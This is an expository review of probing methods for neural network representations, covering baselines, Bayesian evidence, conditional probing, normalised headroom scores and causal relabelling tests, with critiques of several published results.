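*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) measures the inductive bias that a representation gives to a probe for a particular task. Given one representation, the probe may readily favour functions that produce the right labels, while given another it needs many examples to find them.

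Immer and colleagues measure this by Bayesian model evidence. Before training, a prior distribution assigns a probability to every possible setting $\theta$ of the probe's weights. The evidence is the average probability that these settings give to the actual labels $y$, for representations $h$ and a probe design $P$:

$$p(y \mid h, P) = \int p(y \mid h, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta$$

This average is lower for a probe that is more flexible than the task requires. Suppose the four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are labelled with their exclusive-or. A probe that assigns an independent random label to each combination could produce any of the 16 possible labellings, so its evidence for the right one is 1/16. A probe that can compute only the exclusive-or or its opposite, with equal prior probability, has evidence 1/2. Both probes can fit the labels perfectly. Evidence is closely related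 to description length, since transmitting the labels would take 4 bits with the first probe and 1 bit with the second.

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* scores a representation by the highest evidence that any probe design in a family achieves. Different representations did best with different designs, so a comparison with a single design can mislead. For some tasks, fastText's fixed vectors gave a probe a better inductive bias than BERT's context-dependent ones. Information content alone would not predict this, since a context-dependent vector carries at least as much information as the word does.

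The method answers a clearer question than raw accuracy does, but that question is still about learning from the representation. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects that a single number can't test rival explanations of how the bias arises. A representation might help a probe because the network computed the variable, because it stored the information needed to compute the variable in a convenient form, or because it discarded irrelevant detail. The number also doesn't show whether the network's own inductive bias favoured one rule over another during its training. The free cases in Jin and Rinard's design are meant to test this.

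### What a linear probe assumes

Linear probes were the most selective in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, and they can't compute an exclusive-or from two stored bits. But if a network stores two numbers separately, a linear probe can add them by giving each a weight of 1, even if the network never does. Whether a linear probe can do the task itself depends on the task and on how the network stores the inputs. Linear probes can also memorise, as their 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows.

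The restriction also has a drawback, because it assumes something about how the network encodes the variable. For example, a network might place the ten digits around a circle in its activations. Suppose a linear probe predicts the digit as one number, $w^\top h + b$, rounded to the nearest integer. Projecting the circle onto any line puts digits from opposite sides close together, so some very different digits receive similar predictions and the probe fails. A linear probe with a separate score for each digit can succeed, because each score's weight vector can point towards that digit's place on the circle. Someone who tried only the first probe might wrongly conclude that the network no longer encoded the digit.

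When a nonlinear probe does better than a linear one, the difference could come from an encoding that the linear probe missed or from a computation that the nonlinear probe added. In Hewitt and Liang's grammatical task, a nonlinear probe found the right word 92.3% of the time and a simpler one 89.0%. They infer that some information about sentence structure is not available to the simpler probe, but the scores alone don't show whether the improvement came from the network or the probe. Belinkov describes a proposal to report accuracy over a range of probe complexities, which at least shows how much the conclusion depends on the probe's complexity.

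### How many examples the probe sees

A probe needs enough labelled examples to learn a task, so limiting them is another way to restrain it. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on all of their sentences, then on 10% and 1% of them. For part-of-speech tags, the smaller samples raised selectivity and kept accuracy high, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a tag for every word. But on the grammatical task, accuracy dropped considerably.

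In an experiment by Zhang and Bowman (2018), probes on a trained network and an untrained one reached almost the same tagging accuracy, but when the probes had less training data, the one on the trained network was clearly more accurate. A published score therefore means little without the number of examples used to train the probe. Voita and Titov's online code doesn't depend on choosing one number, because it adds up the probe's performance at every stage as the training set grows from 0.1% of the data.

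Comparing two probe scores is unreliable when there are too few examples. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, and proposed a way to estimate how many a comparison needs. A researcher runs a small pilot study, measures the difference between the two scores, and uses a theorem from learning theory to find how many examples would bring each score within half that difference of its best possible value.

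Zhu and colleagues make a mistake in their worked example. They calculate that 40,000 examples would bring the score of a linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers within 0.05 of the best. The calculation needs the number of different probes that 4,097 weights can form, at $2^{32}$ possible values each. They multiply $2^{32}$ by 4,097, but they should raise it to the power 4,097. With that correction, the same formula gives about 73 million examples. Such theorems cover the worst case and usually greatly overestimate how many examples are needed. In their experiments, the recommended sample sizes were large enough to detect the differences reliably, which supports the sizes as a rule of thumb but not as a guarantee.

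### Reading a sum or doing it

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) shows how hard the question is to settle in a current language model. The researchers gave the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 additions with sums below 1,000, such as 327 + 471. They recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before it produced the answer, and trained probes on them to predict the first digit of the correct sum.

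Gemma was wrong in about 1% of some 320,000 such additions, almost always in the first digit. The researchers therefore selected 800 problems so that right and wrong answers were equally common, and trained the probes on 70% of them. In the last layers, three kinds of probe predicted the correct digit more than 90% of the time, so they must often have been right where Gemma was wrong.

Either Gemma had represented the correct sum and failed to output it, or the probes had found the two original numbers and added them. To decide between these, Sun and colleagues trained nonlinear probes at layer 5 of 26 to recover the digits of the original numbers. Accuracy ranged from 88% to 100% across the six digits. If the sum probes could add, they should have predicted the sum from this layer too. They predicted it well only in the deep layers, after accuracy had risen gradually through the earlier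 ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, in which a probe adds the two numbers as soon as both are available. Part of the gap at layer 5 may come from errors in reading the digits, since a probe that needed all six would get them all right only about 78% of the time if its errors were independent. More importantly, later layers may represent the numbers in a form that a probe can easily add before Gemma itself has added them. The researchers report the test on the original digits only for layer 5, so we can't tell how later layers represent them.

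Two other results make this less likely. First, a probe that projected the activations onto a plane and predicted the digit from the angle, as a circular encoding would suggest, did as well as the nonlinear probe. With only two weight vectors and 560 training examples, it would have had difficulty learning addition with carrying. Second, the probe that predicted the digit as a single number failed at every layer. If Gemma had stored the two numbers accurately as quantities along fixed directions, this probe could have added them with suitable weights and rounded to the right digit.

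Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the probes refined partial, noisy information about the sum, which Gemma had failed to use fully, than that they found a clean representation of the correct answer. This explanation, in which both the network and the probe contribute, fits the gradual rise through the layers better than crediting either one alone. How much each contributes doesn't matter for spotting mistakes. Probes trained to predict whether Gemma's answer was right were more than 90% accurate on the balanced set and, without further training, about 85% accurate on the additions within worked solutions to word problems.

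### A limit on what a small probe can memorise

If a probe is small enough, perhaps one can prove that it could not have produced a high score by itself. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prove this for probes that predict the answers to logic puzzles and mathematical problems from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. They keep the network's weights fixed and train a linear classifier on its output. They also train a small adjustment to its input embeddings and a few special tokens that specify the question, so part of the probe acts before the network does.

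Their theorem concerns $N$ yes-or-no labels and a probe whose trained weights can hold at most $P$ bits of information. If the labels are independent coin tosses and the network contains no information about them, the expected accuracy on the training examples satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] \le \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2} \cdot \frac{P}{N}}$$

$N$ coin tosses contain $N$ bits, but the probe's predictions can reflect only the $P$ bits it has stored. With many more examples than stored bits, the probe can do little better than guess. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that high accuracy on a sufficiently complex task must come from what the network already contains.

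The numbers do not support this for the paper's own probes. Its puzzle datasets have 20,000 training examples, so the bound falls below 100% only if the probe holds less than about 14,400 bits. The paper doesn't estimate $P$. The network's vectors have 3,584 entries, so a two-class linear classifier effectively has about that many adjustable numbers. At four bits each, the bound would be 99.8%, before counting the adjustment to the embeddings. The effective capacity may be much smaller, but someone would have to show that.

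The assumption of random labels is a more serious problem because it excludes logic puzzles, the case that first raised the concern. The answer to a logic puzzle follows from the puzzle by a rule, and a probe that has learned the rule doesn't need to store each answer separately. Two hidden units, for example, can compute the exclusive-or for a million pairs of bits. The theorem limits memorising, which held-out examples already guard against, but not how accurately a small probe can compute a learnable rule.

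Zhang and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, using the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised network. On most of their tasks the probe did little better than guessing, so it evidently could not solve those tasks by itself. But on the easiest four-choice version of a task about chains of syllogisms, it was right 57% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The network had learned nothing, so the extra accuracy must have come from the text of the problems and the probe's own training.

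## What a probe score should be compared with

On the syllogism task, a probe on a random network scored 32 points above chance, so comparing a trained network only with chance would wrongly credit those points to training. A probe scores at chance when its input has no connection with the label. But every layer computes its vectors from the text, so when the label can be inferred from the text, almost any layer of any network contains some information about it, and a score above chance rules out very little.

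Scores for different variables are also hard to compare. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, point out that a probe's loss depends on the complexity and scale of its target. So a lower loss for one variable doesn't show that the representation holds more information about that variable than about another.

### Networks with random weights

Researchers noticed early that untrained networks are a hard baseline to beat. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared recurrent networks trained on several tasks with one left at its random starting weights. The probes, which had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, predicted 45 part-of-speech tags and 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives accuracy at the best layer.

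| Source of the prediction | Part of speech, all probe data | Part of speech, 1% of the data | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent tag | 89.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| Untrained network | 93.8% | 79.5% | 85.4% | 62.0% |
| Best language model | 97.0% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 83.9% |

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network did so well when the probe was trained on all the data because its vectors preserved the neighbouring words, which let the probe memorise which tags went with which combinations of words. To check this, they trained probes to identify nearby words, and the untrained networks beat every trained one. With 1% of the data, the probe had seen too few combinations to memorise, and the untrained network scored below the most-frequent-tag rule.

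The first layer scored higher than the second on part-of-speech tags even in the untrained networks, so a trend across layers can come from the architecture. Training can also make a variable harder for a probe to recover. A network trained to predict the next sentence scored as low as 44.3% on parts of speech at its second layer, where the untrained network scored about 90%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to the photographs. Similarly, the 2025 paper reports that a simple probe on the activations of BERT with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance.

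In the proposed test, a researcher gives the network's architecture $B$ fresh sets of random weights and trains the same kind of probe on each. If $k$ of these probes score at least as well as the one on the trained network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

For example, if 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold if none of them matches the trained network.

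Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat the random versions. The sentiment result is weak evidence that BERT doesn't represent sentiment. A linear probe on BERT has 768 weights to fit, and the experiment used only 1,000 sentences, so the probe could do badly even on a good representation. BERT's advantage over the random networks also grew in the later layers.

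A third experiment probed the small language model Pythia-160M for the coordinates of places around the world. This time the random versions kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers and rose slightly through the trained ones. Much of the location information that the probe found was therefore already in the embeddings. If the embeddings had been randomised too, the gap between the trained and random versions would have included their contribution, so researchers need to choose what to randomise according to the claim they want to test.

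### Adding the representation to a baseline

A probe might score higher on a trained network than on a random one only because the trained network makes the current word easier to identify. To find out whether a layer adds information beyond the word's identity, researchers often train one probe on the layer and another on the word embeddings, then subtract the second score from the first. Hewitt and colleagues show that this subtraction can hide what the layer adds.

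Suppose that 90% of the words in a text have their usual tag, and that a layer records only the tags of the other 10%. A probe on the word embeddings scores 90%. A probe on the layer gets the unusual 10% right and can do no better on the rest than guess their most common tag. If that tag covers a fifth of them, the probe gets another 18% right, for a total of 28%. Subtracting the embeddings' score from the layer's gives −62 points, although the layer contains all the tag information that the embeddings lack.

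Conditional probing avoids this by giving the second probe both representations. If $B$ is the baseline and $H$ is the layer, the layer's contribution is

$$\text{score}(B \text{ and } H) - \text{score}(B)$$

In the example, the probe that sees both can reach 100%, so the layer contributes 10 points.

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that ELMo's first layer looked better than its second on parts of speech only because word identities were easier to read there. Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to the same model. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the difference between the layers disappeared. In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, mostly because those layers lost information that the embeddings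 already contained. For sentiment and the names of people and places, conditioning on the embeddings changed almost nothing.

### A floor and a ceiling

A conditional gain has no upper limit to compare it with, yet a low score can be close to the best possible, as it was for the hidden Markov models with the least clear tokens. Garg therefore places each score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score that any predictor could reach from a declared set of simple inputs $O$, and the ceiling is the best that any could reach from the whole input $I$. For a numerical target $T$,

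$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Each fraction is the share of the target's variance that remains for someone who knows those inputs. Garg calls the distance between floor and ceiling the headroom, and normalises a probe's score by the share of the headroom it recovers:

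$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

One application is scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The probe's target depends on how thoroughly the laboratory sequenced each cell, which anyone can work out from the data, and on how much the gene's activity truly varies between cells, which scGPT would have to infer. In one dataset the probe scored 0.81, with a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.97:

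$$U = \frac{0.81 - 0.60}{0.97 - 0.60} = 0.57$$

On another dataset it scored 0.57, but the floor was 0.13 and the ceiling was again 0.97, so $U$ was 0.52. scGPT therefore recovered almost the same share of the headroom on both datasets, even though its raw score was much higher on the first.

### How the headroom can vanish

Garg studied changes in the headroom using small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate of an effect. Study $i$ reports an estimate and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The true effect also differs between studies, with an unreported variance $\tau^2$ that the model has to infer from the scatter of the estimates. The ideal weight for a study is $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, and the probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The simple inputs were the reported variances, and the whole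 input also included the estimates.

If the target hardly depends on the latent variable, the floor rises to the ceiling. For example, a study with a sampling variance of 10 has a weight of 0.100 when $\tau^2$ is 0 and 0.095 when $\tau^2$ is 0.5, so a predictor that ignores $\tau^2$ loses very little. The headroom also vanishes if the input hardly reveals the latent variable, and then the ceiling falls to the floor. Garg proves a bound for each case, where $Z$ is the latent variable and $X$ is the evidence that the whole input adds to the simple inputs:

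$$\text{headroom} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L(O)^2\, \mathrm{Var}(Z \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{headroom} \le \frac{M^2\, I(X; Z \mid O)}{2\, \mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Here $L(O)$ is the most $T$ can change per unit change in $Z$, $M$ is the most $T$ can change over the range of $Z$, and $I(X;Z \mid O)$ is the information the extra evidence gives about $Z$. When either bound is close to zero, a probe on a network that infers $Z$ perfectly can score no better than one on a network that ignores $Z$.

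Garg then tested the transformers on much noisier studies than those in their training data. For the largest model, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, as if the representation had deteriorated.

| | Floor | Ceiling | Probe score | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Noisier data | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The share of the headroom recovered did not fall, and its slight rise is within the variation between training runs. The headroom shrank mostly because the ceiling fell, since noisier estimates carry less information about $\tau^2$. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading, because the gain from adding the representation to the reported variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31 with linear probes, but the headroom, also estimated with linear predictors, fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

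The model's own predictions still got worse, with error rising from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal estimator given the true $\tau^2$. A layer can therefore keep its share of the available information while the model's predictions get worse.

### Four published claims against the text alone

Garg calculated floors for four well-known studies of language models without using any model. For Othello, the simple inputs were summaries of the moves. For the other three, they were counts of short sequences of letters and, in two of them, of words as well. The table gives $R^2$ for places and accuracy for the rest. Ranges cover two model sizes.

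| Claim | Floor | Probe score | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of world places | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.70–0.77 |
| Coordinates of US places | 0.46 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Coordinates of New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 | −0.17–0.04 |
| Othello board by colour, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board by owner, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
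| Age of the user | 0.98 | 0.98 | Headroom too small |

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that Llama-2 represents the locations of places. Place names can contain clues to location, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", but these clues explain only part of the probe's scores for the world and the United States. For New York, borough names and numbers in the text predict location about as well as the larger model's activations do, so the New York scores can't support Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that larger models may form maps of a city. When they tested the probe on boroughs left out of its training, it did only slightly better than chance.

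In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Garg's richest floor is based on who last placed a disc on a square and when, ignoring flips. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares, the encoding that Li and colleagues (2022) used, scored below this floor. When the squares were labelled "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe recovered 92% of the headroom. The results for the relative encoding therefore still support the claim that the model tracks the flips.

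Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported a linear direction that separates true statements from false ones. Within most of their datasets, the wording predicts truth little better than chance. But for comparisons such as "larger than", the text alone gives 97% to 99% accuracy, presumably because a claim that something is larger than a very large number is usually false. High probe scores within the comparison datasets are therefore almost no evidence that the model represents truth. When trained on the comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, a text-only predictor was right 49% of the time and the published probes 97%, so wording cues don't explain that transfer. From "larger than" to "smaller than", however, the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time and the text-only predictor was never right, which suggests that this probe had learned similar cues.

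Chen and colleagues (2024) reported probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. Each probe's score fell within the 95% interval of the text-only baseline. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text contained the attribute by design. The scores do not show whether the chat model represents its user.

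### What the normalised score depends on

The choice of simple inputs can reverse the conclusion. In Othello, using only the move number and the position of the square gives a floor of 0.62, and the linear probe for colour recovers 33% of the headroom above it. When the inputs also include who placed each disc, that figure falls to −30%, meaning the probe scores below the new floor. Garg recommends declaring the simple inputs before seeing the probe scores, and reporting several sets, from the poorest to the richest, when no single choice is obvious.

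For text, Garg's floor also differs slightly from its definition. It is the score that ordinary predictors could reach by learning from the probe's own training examples, and a stronger predictor would raise it. The best possible predictor would score much higher than 0.61, because anyone with an atlas can identify a place from the letters of its name. Garg's ceiling of 1 for text is also a guess. That value is exact for Othello, because the moves determine the board, but too high for places if some of them share a name. The share recovered is understated when the ceiling is too high and overstated when the floor is too low. These errors can be large. In the meta-analysis, the share on the original data was 0.78 with the exact reference points and 0.95 when Garg used linear predictors throughout.

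A probe may score above the floor partly because it computes some of the answer itself. Garg's nonlinear probe for the colour of Othello discs scored 0.89, which closes 45% of the gap between the richest floor and a perfect score. The floor's inputs contain too little information to work out which discs were flipped. A representation that merely stored every move would contain enough, and a flexible probe might learn to work out some of the flips from it. This is much less plausible for the linear probe that scored 0.99. Neither result shows that the model uses the board to choose its moves.

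### Why low scores need the same care

A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of which player is about to move and whether the disc belongs to that player. A linear probe can't compute this from the two facts stored separately. The score of 0.74 for black and white therefore reflects an awkward choice of labels, and a researcher who stopped there would have missed a board that a linear probe with different labels reads almost perfectly.

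A low score can also come from the test data. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, analyse probes that try to detect demographic information, such as gender, in a model's activations. They assume that a fraction $\alpha$ of the texts contain a demographic marker and that the rest are neutral, with labels that are no better than random. The marked texts form two Gaussian clusters whose centres are $s$ standard deviations apart. The score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The best possible score is

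$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\, \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\, \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts are marked, one is, or neither is. If the clusters are 8 standard deviations apart and 30% of the texts are marked, the maximum is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or about 0.75, even though the model separates the marked texts almost perfectly. If the neutral texts lie midway between the clusters, no nonlinear probe can do better either, so this is a ceiling in Garg's sense.

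Hai and Li tested the formula on six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and report that it predicted the scores at every $\alpha$ from a single measurement of $s$. In all six models $s$ was above 8, where the predicted curve barely depends on $s$, so the agreement mainly confirms the arithmetic of mixing marked and neutral texts.

The number of test examples matters as well. With 50 texts from each group, the AUC of a probe that knows nothing has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a score of 0.55 is compatible both with a model that carries no demographic information and with one that carries plenty. Hai and Li argue that an auditor should then report the test as "underpowered" and not the model as "unbiased". They estimate the number of test examples needed as

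$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\,\alpha}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted rate of false alarms, $\gamma$ is the accepted rate of misses, and the $z$ values are the corresponding points of the normal distribution. This approximation holds only when $s$ is small, and at the separations found in language models it asks for too few examples. With 5% of texts marked, $s$ at 8.3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%, it gives about 150, while the full formula for the AUC implies about 870.

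## Separating what the model learned from what the probe learned

A probe that scores higher than baselines using an untrained network or the surface of the text may still be computing part of the answer itself. In the robot programs, for example, it may have learned to execute the commands. A control task can't detect this, because its random labels test only for memorising. Jin and Rinard instead compared the probe's accuracy on the true labels with its accuracy on labels that follow from the same commands under different rules.

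### The same commands with different meanings

Suppose the robot faces north and receives the commands "turn right", "move", "turn right". It ends up one square to the east, facing south. If the two turning commands exchanged meanings, the same program would take it one square to the west, again facing south. A probe that has only the starting grid and the list of commands learns what the commands mean from its labels, and both sets of meanings are equally easy to learn. If probes do worse with the exchanged meanings, something in the representations must make the original ones easier to learn.

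This test is fair only if the altered rules stay close to the original language. Jin and Rinard let commands take on each other's meanings but don't allow new meanings, such as a diagonal jump of three squares. Programs must still run one command at a time.

They first released this experiment in 2023 and published it in 2024. They gave their trained model new sets of starting and final grids and let it write programs to match. At each command, they averaged the model's vectors across its layers to get a single vector of 1,024 numbers. The score is the geometric mean of the probes' accuracies on the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle blocked its way.

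New probes then learned from the same vectors, but with labels generated under two altered sets of rules. The first set swaps left and right turns. The second changes all five commands: picking up a marker becomes turning right, putting one down becomes turning left, turning right becomes moving, turning left becomes turning right, and moving becomes turning left.

| Probe | Original rules | Turns swapped | All five commands changed |
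|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the altered rules, which is evidence that the vectors hold more than a record of the text. But the largest probe still scored 80.6% on rules the model had never encountered. That probe may have executed the commands itself or converted the true state into the altered one. When the turns are swapped and no obstacles are in the way, the robot follows the mirror image of its true path, so a probe that can read the true state only needs to reflect it. We therefore can't tell from the size of the drop what share of the original score came from the model.

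The training history is better evidence that the comparison removes some of the probe's contribution. Early in training, the model wrote repetitive programs, and at one point it answered every request with nine commands to pick up a marker. Probes scored well on some of these early versions because there were so few different programs to learn. The gap in probe scores between the original labels and those with swapped turns was close to zero then and grew as the model learned to write correct programs, which it eventually did 92.4% of the time. With all five commands changed, the early gap was noisy and often negative, so those rules were sometimes easier for the probe than the original ones.

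Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state after commands that the model had not yet written. The largest probe was 79.2% accurate one command ahead and 77.3% accurate two commands ahead. Knowing the present state exactly and guessing that it wouldn't change would give 83.9% and 75.6%. This baseline is demanding because the probe had only imperfect access to the present state, but the probe beat it only at two commands ahead, and by just 1.7 points. The model's input also included the final grid, which shows where the robot is heading. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model plans particular commands in advance.

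### Three paths from the rules to the score

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard ask when a drop like this proves that the model learned something. They extend the structural causal model of the text to include the training of the language model and the training and scoring of the probe. The true rules $M$ then affect the probe's accuracy through three paths: they shape the text the model learns from, supply the labels that train the probe, and supply the labels that score it. Only the first path concerns what the model learned.

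Let $\text{acc}(M_0, M_1)$ be the expected accuracy when the model learns from text generated by the rules $M_0$ and the probe's labels, for both training and scoring, come from the rules $M_1$. To isolate the first path, a researcher would train a second model on text generated by altered rules $M'$ and keep the true labels for the probe. The resulting difference is the indirect effect:

$$\text{NIE}_{M,M'} = \text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M', M)$$

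Training a large language model a second time is usually too expensive. Jin and Rinard therefore keep the model and change the labels. They measure what we can call the mediated accuracy:

$$\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M, M')$$

This requires only a second probe. The following made-up numbers show how the two differences are related.

| | True labels | Altered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on text from the true rules | 80% | 65% |
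| Model trained on text from the altered rules | 65% | 80% |

The mediated accuracy is the difference across the top row, and the indirect effect is the difference down the first column. Both are 15 points here, but they can differ. If both models only recorded the commands, and the altered rules were harder for a probe to learn, both rows might be 80% and 65%. The mediated accuracy would still be 15 points, even though the training text had no effect.

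To exclude such cases, Jin and Rinard call $M'$ a valid baseline only if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{acc}(M', M') \ge \text{acc}(M, M), \qquad \text{acc}(M, M') \ge \text{acc}(M', M)$$

The first condition means that the altered labels are at least as easy to predict as the true ones when each probe is applied to a model trained under the matching rules. The second is the same comparison for mismatched models. Values of 80% and 65% in both rows violate both conditions.

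Their proposition is that, with a valid baseline, a positive mediated accuracy implies a positive indirect effect. It also implies a positive effect when the two sets of rules exchange roles. The proof takes one line for each effect. By the second condition,

$$\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M', M) \;\ge\; \text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M, M')$$

and by the first,

$$\text{acc}(M', M') - \text{acc}(M, M') \;\ge\; \text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M, M')$$

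In both cases, the left-hand side is one of the two effects and the right-hand side is the mediated accuracy, so each effect is at least as large as the mediated accuracy.

The published proof also concludes that the first effect can't exceed the second. This is wrong, because one step uses an incorrect expression for the second effect. If the lower left entry in the table were 60%, both conditions would still hold, but the first effect would be 20 points and the second 15. The proposition doesn't depend on this step.

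Both conditions involve the bottom row of the table, which nobody has measured. A researcher can therefore avoid training a second model only if they have some other reason to believe the conditions hold.

### When relabelling makes a baseline valid

For their main result, Jin and Rinard rotate the meanings of three commands, so that "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward, and "move" turns it right. They argue that this baseline is valid because the true and altered rules are "clearly symmetric from a language modeling perspective".

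The argument works for the first condition. The model starts from random weights, so the command names have no meaning before training. If random programs use all the commands equally often, renaming the commands turns text from the altered world into ordinary text. A model trained on text from the altered world, with altered labels, is then in the same position as the actual model with true labels, so the two expected accuracies are equal, at least when averaged over many training runs.

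The second condition compares models with labels that don't match their training. Renaming the commands again turns a model from the altered world into an ordinary model, but also changes the labels. If the altered rules swap two commands, the true labels become the swapped ones, because a swap is its own inverse. Both sides of the condition then describe the same experiment, so they are equal.

A three-way rotation isn't its own inverse, so after renaming, the true labels become those of the reverse rotation, in which "turn right" moves the robot forward, "move" turns it left and "turn left" turns it right. The second condition therefore holds only if a probe on the actual model does at least as well with the rotated labels as with the reversed ones. Symmetry doesn't guarantee this, but training another probe on the reversed labels would show whether it's true, without retraining the language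 model.

The gap in the argument probably makes little practical difference. Since the first condition holds with equality, the second effect equals the mediated accuracy, even for a rotation. Jin and Rinard also repeated the experiment with "move" and "turn left" swapped, a baseline for which symmetry guarantees both conditions. The results were nearly identical to those for the rotation.

When Jin and Rinard swapped the two turning commands instead, the mediated accuracy was mostly noise around zero. This baseline is also valid, but it isn't very useful because most of the altered paths are mirror images of the true ones, which makes the labels too similar. Even if a model tracked the robot perfectly, a probe might predict both sets of labels equally well. Jin and Rinard therefore hold that a null result with one valid baseline doesn't count against the hypothesis, while one positive result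 is enough to accept it. That follows from the proposition if the expected accuracies are known exactly. With measured accuracies, a researcher who tried enough baselines would eventually get a positive result by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation here because two of the three baselines gave clearly positive results.

### Problems with the first experiment

By these standards, the two sets of altered rules in the first experiment were not adequate controls, as Jin and Rinard acknowledge. The set that changed all five commands made the probe's task harder. Putting down or picking up a marker doesn't affect the robot's position or direction, so only three of the five commands mattered for the probe's task under the original rules, while all five mattered under the altered ones. The drops of 6 to 12 points could therefore partly reflect this added difficulty.

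The other problem affected both sets. The model wrote its programs after seeing the final grids, which the true rules had produced. The vectors could therefore contain information about the true rules that came from the text used for probing rather than from training. For example, a record of the final grid would help a probe predict the last few states under the true rules, but much less under the altered ones.

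In the second experiment, Jin and Rinard used random programs of 1 to 15 commands and replaced the final grid with a copy of the starting grid, which removes the clue. The clue's absence may explain why swapping the turns lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 5.9 points in the first experiment but had no clear effect in the second, although the probes' training also differed.

The change meant that the model had to process text that conflicted with what it had learned. In the training corpus, each program leads from the starting grid to the final one, whereas few random programs leave the grid as it was. This mismatch probably contributed to the lower accuracies in the second experiment, where nonlinear probes trained and scored on the same group of states reached between 48% and 58%.

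### Bound and free states

By the end of the model's training, the mediated accuracy was significantly positive for all three probes in all four combinations of bound and free states. The table gives approximate figures for the two nonlinear probes when they were trained and scored on the same group of states. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| States | Probe | True labels | Mediated accuracy | Altered labels |
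|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | One hidden layer | 48% | 12 points | 36% |
| Bound | Two hidden layers | 51% | 15 points | 36% |
| Free | One hidden layer | 52% | 4 points | 48% |
| Free | Two hidden layers | 58% | 7 points | 51% |

The model seems to represent the free states better than the bound ones by raw accuracy, but worse by mediated accuracy. The difference arises because the free states were easier for the probes whichever rules supplied the labels, as the last column shows. This may be because half of the free states occur within the first five commands, when the robot has not gone far and there is little to work out.

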